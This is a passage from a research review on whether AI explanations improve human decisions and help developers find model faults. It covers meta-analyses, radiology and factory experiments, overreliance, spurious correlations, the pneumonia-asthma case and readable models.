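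Guo and colleagues applied this to data from two earlier studies. In one, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and most of the explanations contained almost no useful information that people's own judgement had missed. Researchers could have predicted from a small trial without explanations that the explanations would not help. In the other study, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, which they did badly without help. Highlighting the words that LIME rated as important raised their accuracy by 10 points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. The margins of error overlap, so much of the benefit may not have come from the information the explanation gave about the model.

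## Do people make better decisions with AI when they see explanations?

On average, explanations improve people's decisions only slightly. The most thorough estimate comes from *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 33 experiments from 27 articles. Participants answered questions that had a correct answer, such as whether a review was fake. Some saw an AI system's predictions with explanations, some saw only the predictions, and some had no help.

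Haag reports standardised mean differences (SMDs), which divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation of individual scores. People using AI with explanations scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people without help (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), but only 0.09 higher than people using AI without explanations (0.01 to 0.16). If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, these are gains of 5.2 and 0.9 points. The two comparisons draw on partly different experiments, so one gain can't simply be subtracted from the other, but most of the benefit evidently comes from the AI's prediction rather than the explanation.

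Even the gain of 0.09 may be an overestimate, because experiments with a higher risk of bias reported larger benefits from explanations. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias by looking for problems such as unclear random assignment or the exclusion of many participants from the analysis.

| Experiments comparing AI with and without explanations | Gain from explanations (SMD) | 95% interval |
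|---|---|---|
| All | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar cases | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The interval for low-risk experiments includes zero, so they don't show that explanations help, but they don't rule out a modest benefit. Haag was fairly lenient, and counted an experiment as low risk if its only flaw was that the researchers hadn't published a plan in advance.

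The differences between types of explanation could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49), so the table is not good evidence that attributions work better than counterfactuals. The intervals for similar cases and counterfactuals are wide enough to include both a useful benefit and real harm.

Results also varied between experiments, and in the comparison with AI without explanations, about half of that variation was not due to sampling error. When Haag removed five unusual results, this share fell to 15%, while the average gain hardly changed, at 0.10. Most experiments therefore seem to have found roughly the same small effect, and a few found something quite different. Working out why those few differed may be more useful than estimating the average more precisely.

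The analysis left out experiments in which people saw explanations only after finishing a task, so it doesn't show whether explanations help people learn. It also measured only whether decisions were correct, so an average gain near zero could hide a rise in overreliance.

### Feedback and learning

A bank that already has an accurate model may care more about whether its loan officers improve on the model than about whether explanations help them. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination did better than people alone (0.64 on a scale like Haag's) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). Whether people saw explanations made no significant difference. That finding agrees with Haag's but is weaker evidence,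 because it compares experiments that differ in many other ways.

The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered much more than explanations did. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, with an effect size of 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance compared with the AI alone, with an effect size of 0.54. In experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 69%. On pictures of birds, people were 81% accurate and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%.

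Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. This weakens the case for explanations as a safeguard, because models have improved a great deal since these experiments, which all appeared by June 2023. The average user probably knows more than the model on fewer tasks now.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the experiments gave people little chance to find out when the AI was reliable. They re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. In a typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers included any condition with feedback.

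In studies with explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive but uncertain (0.30, interval −0.18 to 0.48), and it came from 24 results, compared with 148 for explanations alone. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

The −0.31 compares the combination with the better of the two alone, not with a combination that lacked explanations, so it does not measure the harm done by explanations. The figures also do not show that feedback caused the improvement, because no study varied feedback experimentally. Researchers who gave feedback may also have chosen tasks that suited people better. However, the pattern kept the same direction when Berger and colleagues adjusted for other features of the studies.

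Still, explanations and feedback plausibly work better together. A loan officer can learn from an explanation that a low score is based mainly on a short credit history. If she also learns how earlier loans turned out, she may notice that such scores are often wrong for recent immigrants and start to overrule them. Without that feedback, she can't tell which explanations accompany wrong scores.

Banks would struggle to provide that feedback promptly, and a loan officer never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A radiologist may get a biopsy result within weeks, but usually only for patients who seemed ill enough to need one. Berger and colleagues warn that delayed or noisy feedback hinders learning.

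### Factory workers and radiologists with heatmaps

Some of the most favourable evidence comes from specialists doing tasks close to their normal work. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland looked for defects in 200 pictures of circuit boards. Each worker saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and an AI quality score from 0 to 100. A randomly chosen group also saw heatmaps showing possible defects the AI had detected. In a second experiment, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, with similar scores and heatmaps.

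The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items people caught and the share of good items they passed.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions caught | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
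| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Both groups improved by more than you would expect from Haag's average, and neither took longer to decide. For the factory workers, every measure in the table improved. Nearly three quarters of the workers who saw heatmaps did better than the AI alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%.

The radiologists' results were less reassuring. With heatmaps, they didn't find more lesions, and they overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes. They improved only by raising fewer false alarms. The figures imply that they correctly cleared about 77% of the healthy X-rays with heatmaps, compared with 68% without them. This is useful because a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary scan, but the heatmaps may have made it harder to catch the AI's errors.

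The rates for wrong predictions are also based on very few cases. The AI's reported accuracy implies that it made five mistakes on the 200 circuit boards and five on the 50 X-rays, and different mistakes could have given quite different results. Because the AI was right on the other 45 X-rays, radiologists could improve their scores just by agreeing with it more often.

The two groups may have differed because they had different work left to do after seeing a heatmap. A factory worker could compare the highlighted component with the faultless board and see that a part was missing. A radiologist who looked at a highlighted patch of lung still had to decide whether a faint shadow was a lesion. In a separate test, people recruited online also inspected the circuit boards better with heatmaps, by 6.3 points, which suggests that the comparison takes little expertise once somebody knows where to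 look.

Heatmaps have helped less in other experiments. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone and 87.7% accurate with an AI prediction. Adding a saliency map raised accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a review of 68 user studies of saliency maps, found that the maps can help, but that it is quite common for them to have no effect or even worsen performance. The AI's accuracy strongly affected the results, while the choice of explanation method had surprisingly little effect.

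### Radiologists with a language model's reasoning

Language models can explain a diagnosis in words, which should give a doctor more to check than a coloured patch on an image. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short history and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. Of the other three, one saw a short answer from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, one saw its list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, and one saw its step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis.

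Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those working alone and 7.2 points higher than those who saw the short answer (interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

Their own results give reasons to doubt this. GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step, so the groups received advice of different quality. Its diagnosis was correct in 16 of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 15 with the short answer. When it gave a list of diagnoses, the first was correct in 13. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for these differences, but it had no significant effect when the researchers kept only the cases where all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong.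 Excluding the other cases also removes some of those where the advice made the most difference, so this result doesn't show that the reasoning was useless.

When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists adopted the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the short answer, so the longer explanation doesn't seem to have helped them spot errors. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it 94.0% of the time if the step-by-step explanation contained an error and 90.8% of the time if it didn't. The radiologists don't seem to have judged the diagnosis by the quality of the reasoning.

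The list of five diagnoses did worst, even though it imitates the way doctors normally work through a difficult case. Radiologists adopted its first suggestion 80.0% of the time when both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of options makes people less likely to think of others.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one would probably get more of these cases right. That would raise the radiologists' accuracy in every group, but it wouldn't necessarily make them better at noticing the remaining errors.

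### When the AI is wrong

An experiment that includes no wrong AI advice can make explanations look safer than they are. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the researchers used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. They acknowledge that the results could differ when the advice is wrong.

Specialists often follow wrong advice even when it comes without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among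 inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

Wrong AI suggestions can also lead mammogram readers to miss cancers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a 2026 study in which the typical reader caught 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that there was nothing to find. Eye-tracking showed that readers spent less time looking at the scans in those cases. To help, an explanation displayed beside the scan would have to counteract this tendency to look less.

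The largest test of whether explanations counteract such errors in medicine found no protective effect. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) studied hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The Hospitalist, a medical magazine, reports that 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. The explanations were based on the patients' images.

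Jabbour and colleagues found that a normal AI model with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their accuracy without AI. A model they had made systematically biased lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not offset the harm. The 4.4 points combine the effects of the prediction and the explanation, so they don't show how much the explanation added. The failure with the biased model matters more for safety, because one of the main purposes of explanations is to expose a model that relies on the wrong thing.

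AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a much smaller experiment from 2026 that suggests the opposite. Pesapane and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. The radiologists worked first alone, then with an AI recommendation, and finally with the recommendation and a heatmap. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category on the standard scale for rating mammograms.

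Heatmaps roughly halved how often altered recommendations misled readers, which is the kind of mistake explanations should prevent. When readers saw the altered recommendation before making up their minds, they followed it 36.1% of the time without heatmaps and 17.8% with them. When they gave their own assessment first, the AI led them to abandon a correct answer in 33.9% of the altered cases without heatmaps and 17.2% with them. The least experienced readers benefited most in absolute terms.

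But the readers always saw the heatmaps last, after reading the same mammograms twice and spending a full session with the AI, so some of the improvement could be due to practice. The way the researchers created the errors may also have helped. If the heatmap still came from the model's original assessment, it would not have matched the altered recommendation, and readers could have noticed the mismatch. They might not get this clue when a model makes a real mistake, because the heatmap and the recommendation then come from the same faulty calculation.

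The result from Jabbour and colleagues should count for more because they had many more participants and compared clinicians who saw explanations with clinicians who did not. It may not apply to specialists, though. A breast radiologist looking at a heatmap knows what a tumour looks like, while a hospital doctor may be less confident reading an X-ray and so have less reason to disagree with the AI. However, AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports that AI annotations helped doctors from other specialties more than they helped radiologists, so people who lack expertise can still benefit when the advice is good.

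### The cost of checking an answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a reason for these mixed results. It argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, so showing how the AI reasoned is not enough. A route drawn through a maze allows verification because anyone can trace it and see whether it hits a wall. A list of the factors behind a loan score mostly does not, since an officer can agree that the applicant has large debts without learning whether she will repay.

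Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, turn a similar idea into predictions about behaviour. They treat overreliance as a choice: people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain. In a simplified version, suppose a right answer is worth $R$ to the person, the AI is right with probability $p$, and checking costs effort worth $c$ but always reveals the right answer. Accepting the AI's answer without looking is worth $pR$ on average, and checking is worth $R - c$. Checking therefore pays only if

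$$c < (1-p)R$$

If the AI is right 80% of the time and a right answer is worth 100, checking pays only when it costs less than 20. An explanation can reduce overreliance only by bringing the cost from above this limit to below it:

| Situation | Cost of checking without explanation | Cost of checking with explanation | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 10 | 10 | Checking, with or without the explanation |
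| Hard task, simple explanation | 40 | 10 | Checking, but only with the explanation |
| Hard task, complicated explanation | 40 | 35 | Accepting the answer, with or without the explanation |
| Hard task, simple explanation, AI right 95% of the time | 40 | 10 | Accepting the answer, with or without the explanation |

The explanation changes nothing in three of these four situations, so we would expect an average effect close to zero across a mixed set of experiments. Vasconcelos and colleagues think earlier experiments mostly used explanations that took about as much effort to check as the task itself. For example, estimating a meal's calories from an AI's list of ingredients is hardly easier than estimating them from the photograph.

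In five experiments, 731 people tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people followed the AI's wrong answers equally often with and without explanations. In harder mazes, explanations reduced this overreliance. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced it more. Overreliance also fell when a correct answer earned more money. The last experiment measured how much money an explanation was worth to people, and people valued it more when the maze was harder or the explanation was simpler.

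This is good evidence that people respond to how much effort checking takes, because the researchers varied that effort directly. It also shows that overreliance isn't simply a fixed weakness of human thinking, so an employer could reduce it by giving staff more time or rewarding them for catching errors. Another option is to force people to engage. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study that made participants think more for themselves, for example by having them wait for the explanation. The participants followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers, but also fewer of its right ones, and they did best under the conditions they liked and trusted least.

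The formula also implies a drawback for safety, which is that as an AI system gets more accurate, people gain less from checking each answer and so have good reason to stop reading explanations. At 99% accuracy, checking is worthwhile only if a right answer is worth more than 100 times the effort of checking. A rare error could kill a patient, but a tired radiologist with 80 more scans to read may still weigh that effort against the much smaller consequences for themselves.

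Outside the maze, the account fits the factory experiment well. The heatmap showed workers where to look, the faultless board showed them what they should see, and they became more accurate without taking any longer. The account also fits the radiologists in the same study reasonably well, since a heatmap shortened their search for a lesion but they still had to make the hard part of the judgement themselves. It is also consistent with the small average differences between attributions, counterfactuals and similar cases, because the same type of explanation can make one answer easy to check and not help with another.

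The experiment with GPT-4 fits this account less well. A radiologist can check a step-by-step argument against the scan, and several of its claims should be quicker to check than the whole diagnosis. Yet radiologists who saw these arguments followed wrong diagnoses as often as those who saw a short answer. Perhaps checking a 190-word explanation was too much work, or perhaps the steps sounded so reasonable that nobody felt a need to check them. The account allows for either, which is a weakness, because after any experiment one can explain the result by saying that the explanation must have been easy or hard to check.

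For a better test, researchers could first time people as they verify answers with and without an explanation. They could then use those times to predict where explanations will reduce overreliance, and only then run the experiment. The maze studies come close to this, but they use a task where a person can always find the right answer with enough effort.

Fok and Weld argue that for most tasks, no explanation method makes it easy to verify the AI's answer. The clearest case is predictions about the future, since nobody can check today whether a loan applicant will repay in 2030. An explanation can still help the loan officer check the facts behind the score. If it shows that the applicant lost 12 points for her debts, but her bank statement shows that she paid off the largest one last month, the officer can correct the record and run the model again. This catches errors in the applicant's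 data, but not errors in what the model has learned.

### Deciding who should do the task

Explanations may also help without people checking the AI's answers. *Knowing (Not) to Know* describes two experiments in which professionals decided, case by case, whether to make a prediction themselves or hand it to an AI. In one, 149 German estate agents predicted the listing prices of apartments. In the other, 200 people working in finance and insurance predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. Before starting, a randomly chosen group saw charts of how each input generally affected the AI's predictions, along with three examples. Participants could not see the AI's predictions for their own cases until the end, so they had nothing to verify.

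Still, people who had seen the charts judged their own ability more accurately, delegated more often and chose better which cases to delegate. This happened mainly when people saw that the AI weighed factors differently than they did, which made them less overconfident. If a loan officer thinks it hardly matters whether an applicant is a new customer, but sees that the AI gives this a lot of weight, she may doubt her own judgement of new customers and leave those applications to the AI.

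This result limits Fok and Weld's claim that explanations are useful only for verification, though they were writing about people who receive advice and then decide for themselves. It also shows that an explanation can help even when people get no feedback on individual cases, since the experimenters gave none. Explanations may work better when people delegate decisions to an AI than when they take its advice. The officer has to read the explanation only once, instead of 80 times a day, and she only needs to learn where she is weaker than the AI.

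Explanations help a bank employee only if the AI's reasoning is better than hers where they disagree. If a quirk in old data has led the model to rate new customers as risky, a chart explaining its output could make her doubt a correct judgement and defer to the model in the cases where the bank most needs her to disagree.

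## Do explanations help developers find and correct faults?

If a quirk in old data leads a bank's model to rate new customers as risky, a developer who finds it can fix the problem for everyone, while a loan officer can only overrule the model one application at a time. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites a survey by Bhatt and colleagues which found that organisations often use explanations only for internal troubleshooting and don't show them to users. But according to *The role of explainability throughout the MLOps lifecycle*, researchers have studied explanations of systems already in use much more than explanations for auditing a model before release.

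Developers most often hope that explanations will reveal spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the right answer in the training data but not in use. Ordinary testing tends to miss them because the test data usually come from the same source and contain the same patterns. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) built a realistic example by training a network to tell healthy tissue from breast cancer metastases in microscope images. About 98% of the healthy images came from one hospital, whose images are pinkish, and 98% of the cancerous ones came from another, whose images are more purple. The network scored 99% on validation images with the same mix, but 55.3% on test images where every combination of hospital and diagnosis was equally common. A network that used only colour would score 98%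 and 50% respectively.

A developer might become suspicious because 99% is implausibly good, or because she knows that the hospitals' equipment colours images differently. She can look for the fault in saliency maps, but a single map may not help much, since the colour covers the whole picture. Delzer and Bender therefore used Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which computes a map for every picture and groups similar maps together. Ideally, one group contains the pictures that the network classified by colour and another contains those it classified by the cells. The developer can then change the data, for example by adding pinkish images of cancer, or change the model so that it ignores colour. Finally, she has to measure accuracy on new images in which colour and diagnosis are unrelated, because she may have changed only how the maps look.

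### The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective

People found the best-known fault of this kind because they could read one of the models. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted inputs. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing would score 0.5.

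The project also tried a method that learns if-then rules. It was less accurate, but the researchers could read the rules, and one rule lowered the predicted risk for patients with asthma. Asthma actually makes pneumonia much more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The model learned from deaths after treatment, but it was meant to help decide who needed treatment. A hospital that followed it might have sent asthmatics home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

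The researchers reasoned that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, perhaps by removing the asthma input or retraining without asthmatic patients. They rejected the networks anyway because they couldn't tell what else was wrong. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually aggressive care, and a network could then have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The project went ahead with logistic regression instead. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but anybody could change its asthma weight from negative to zero or positive.

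Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues applied a newer type of readable model to the records of 14,199 patients from the project. It adds up one graph for each input and a few heatmaps for pairs of inputs:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j), \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{score}}}$$

Here $\beta_0$ sets the average risk, and each $f_j$ is a curve that shows how one input, such as age, raises or lowers the score. The asthma graph again lowered the score. Suppose an average patient scores −2.2, which is a 10% risk of death, and the asthma graph subtracts 0.5. An otherwise average patient with asthma then has a predicted risk of 6%. If a doctor deletes the graph, the prediction returns to 10%. If she redraws it to add 0.5, the prediction becomes 15%. Neither edit changes the rest of the model. The right amount to add is a medical judgement,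 because she can't estimate it from these data. The effect of dropping the asthma input and retraining would be harder to predict, since the graphs for related inputs, such as wheezing, could change to capture part of the same pattern.

Reading the model also revealed suspected faults that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because patients with either one also received earlier or more aggressive care. The oddly shaped graph for heart rate led the researchers to discover that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because all normal rates had been recorded as 0.

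Caruana and colleagues did not test an edited model on new patients, and ordinary test data would not have shown whether the edit was right. The asthmatics in those data had also received intensive care, so correcting the model would probably have made it look less accurate. A fair test would need asthmatics who had not received the extra care, and withholding it for a test would be unethical.

### Planting faults to see whether explanations expose them

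The pneumonia researchers could read their model's rules, but post hoc explanations are needed for the harder task of exposing faults in models that nobody can read. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested such explanations in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020). They trained a network to tell birds from dogs, using images that placed every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. When they showed the network backgrounds without animals, it chose the animal paired with that background in training 97% of the time. The attribution methods did well in this test because their maps emphasised the background.

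The maps were less useful for revealing other faults. When the researchers mislabelled 10% of the training images, the maps for those images looked much the same as maps from a network trained with the right labels. When they reset some of a network's weights, the maps from several methods barely changed, as in the randomisation tests.

Even a good map did not lead people to a firm decision. In the same study, 54 people played quality testers at a company selling a model that identifies dog breeds, and rated how likely they were to recommend it from 1 to 5. When the model relied on image backgrounds, most people noticed that the maps did not highlight what they expected. Yet the median rating was 2 or 3, depending on how the maps were made, compared with 3 or 4 for a sound model. People rejected models with wrong labels or reset weights more firmly, but mainly because they could see that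 the predictions were wrong. They might rely more on the maps for subjects they know less well than dogs.

The researchers in that study knew where to look. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when a developer does not know where to look. They added a spurious signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of a single class, such as hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They then added the signal to images of other classes to check whether the network relied on it. They counted the network as faulty if more than 85% of its predictions switched to the class that had the signal in training, and as sound if fewer than 10% did.

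When the researchers knew about the tag and chose images that contained it, the attribution maps highlighted it. No attribution method was reliable for the blur, even when the researchers knew about it. The maps also gave false alarms by highlighting the tag for fault-free networks that ignored it.

A developer who doesn't know about the tag may only look at images without one. For these images, the study compared the maps of faulty and sound networks and concluded that the methods could not conclusively reveal an unknown signal. However, for three of the four attribution methods, the two sets of maps had a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42, where 1 means identical, so the fault did have some effect on them. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score the methods and argues that some of them may detect unknown spurious correlations. But a developer rarely has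 a sound network to compare with, and a difference between two maps doesn't identify the fault.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate dog-breed models on the same scale of 1 to 5. They told only some participants about the possible spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings for a model that relied on such a signal.

| Explanation | Not told about signals | Told about signals |
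|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made uninformed people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. Some of that doubt was indiscriminate, since people who saw the most influential training images also gave a sound model a 3. Those who saw attribution maps gave a sound model a 4, so the maps did provide some warning of the fault. The only group that rejected the faulty model knew about the signals and saw TCAV scores, which measure how strongly a model responds to a concept the user has defined. TCAV can therefore confirm a fault only if someone already suspects it.

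### Do repairs improve accuracy on new data?

Developers can often repair a fault once they know what it is. Delzer and Bender tested five repairs on nine versions of five image datasets. Two of the repairs, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) and Group DRO, used no explanations. DFR retrains a network's last layer on a small set in which all the groups, such as pinkish images of cancer, are equally common. Group DRO retrains the whole network with extra weight on the groups where it does worst.

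P-ClArC and RR-ClArC look for the direction in the network's activations that corresponds to the spurious feature. P-ClArC removes the component along that direction from the activations, while RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to it. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) generates slightly altered images that change the network's answer, and a teacher judges each one. If an image of healthy tissue has only become more purple, the teacher still labels it healthy, and CFKD adds it to the training data with that label.

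The table gives the average accuracy across groups on new images. In the version with the weaker correlation, hospital was correlated with diagnosis for only one of the two classes. The follicle images come from a medical dataset in which the correlation between a follicle's size and its stage of growth arose naturally.

| Repair | Tissue, strong correlation | Tissue, weaker correlation | Ovarian follicles | Mean of all nine versions |
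|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 75.4% | 72.5% | 64.7% |
| DFR | 63.2% | 81.8% | 82.7% | 68.8% |
| Group DRO | 72.6% | 81.0% | 79.2% | 71.3% |
| P-ClArC | 72.1% | 81.5% | 76.6% | 75.2% |
| RR-ClArC | 81.3% | 75.1% | 79.8% | 78.9% |
| CFKD | 78.7% | 75.4% | 83.9% | 84.1% |

This is good evidence that repairs based on explanations can make a model much more accurate on new data. The ranking of the methods is less certain. CFKD's teacher was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert, and a developer who had such data could simply train her model on them. Bender also helped to develop CFKD. DFR was at a disadvantage because on most datasets it had only 32 images to learn from, and the faulty network usually classified all of them correctly already. CFKD also did harm on the tissue images with the weaker correlation, where it left average accuracy unchanged but lowered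 accuracy in the worst group from 42.1% to 36.2%.

A bigger problem is that every method in the table except CFKD received correct labels showing which images had the spurious feature. When Delzer and Bender tried to obtain these labels with SpRAy, they got usable ones for only five of the nine versions. Automatic grouping almost never worked, so they picked out the groups by eye, and they doubt that somebody who didn't already know about the fault could have done the same. On the tissue images with the strong correlation, SpRAy singled out pictures with a black bar instead of separating the colours. The bar appeared only in images of healthy tissue, so it may have been a second spurious correlation, but a developer who fixed it would have left the main fault in place. A poor diagnosis can also be worse than none, as when RR-ClArC, using SpRAy's labels, reduced the network's accuracy on the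 follicle images from 72.5% to 68.8%.

Other recent work relies more on people to diagnose faults. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) includes people's reasons for the right answers in the training. When the training data had spurious features, these models did better than the alternatives on clean test sets for all three datasets. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) studies image classifiers that base their answers on readable concepts. In six sessions, computer science students marked the concepts they thought were spurious.

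*Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) compares explanation methods by how accurate a model becomes after its developers remove the spurious features and retrain it. It measures accuracy on test data where the spurious correlation no longer holds. This is a much better standard than whether an explanation map looks sensible. But the test gives every method a mask showing exactly where the spurious watermark is, so it provides little evidence of whether the methods help developers find one.

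### Should developers use models they can read?

The developers on the pneumonia project could find the asthma fault without suspecting it first, because they could read the model's rules. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that when the stakes are high, developers should generally use models that are readable by design instead of explaining black boxes afterwards.

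Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation can never be completely faithful, because it would then be equivalent to the model and the developer could use it instead. Even an explanation that predicts a model's outputs well may use different inputs from the model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether somebody will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica imitated it with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But COMPAS may have used only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. This objection is strong against explanations that imitate a whole model, but weaker against narrow claims about a single decision, which a developer can check by rerunning the model.

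Complicated models also create more opportunities for mistakes. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, many from questionnaires. If staff mistype 1% of the inputs, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their data.

Most developers would still accept these drawbacks for a more accurate model. But Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for tables with meaningful columns. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The program that found them minimises

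$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, the method adds a rule only if that lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard, but it took less than a minute on these data.

COMPAS is a fairly weak benchmark because experts designed it by hand, but Rudin's other examples are stronger evidence. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, the organisers asked for a black box and an explanation of it, yet readable models predicted just as well. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on the same data. Reading the results and then correcting the data produced much larger gains.

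Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect readable models to do well. Many different models can often fit a limited dataset with nearly the same accuracy. The larger and more varied this set of models is, the more likely it is to include a simple one. The argument is plausible for medical records with a few dozen columns, but it doesn't guarantee that an accurate, simple model exists for any particular task.

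Caruana and colleagues' results for hospital records support Rudin on tables:

| Method | Pneumonia deaths (AUC) | Readmission within 30 days (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forests | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Readable graphs and heatmaps | 0.858 | 0.783 |

Random forests and boosted trees combine too many decision trees for anyone to follow. The table includes no neural networks, but *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later talk, reports that the readable pneumonia model was as accurate as the best of the original networks. All these comparisons date from 2018 or earlier, so they don't show how readable models compare with the best current methods for tabular data.

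The readmission model has more than 4,000 graphs and heatmaps, so Caruana and colleagues examined only the six most important ones for each of three patients. They found the predictions for these patients easy to understand, but a fault like the asthma rule could easily be in the ones they didn't examine.

For images, Rudin relies on networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head or throat of a sparrow. These networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they were based on. But they are only partly readable, because the network still learns what counts as similar. A developer can see that the network matched two patches of tissue, but not whether it matched them by their cells or their colour. For tasks such as summarising or translating text, Rudin offers no readable alternative, and the leading systems are now language models far too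 large for anyone to follow directly.

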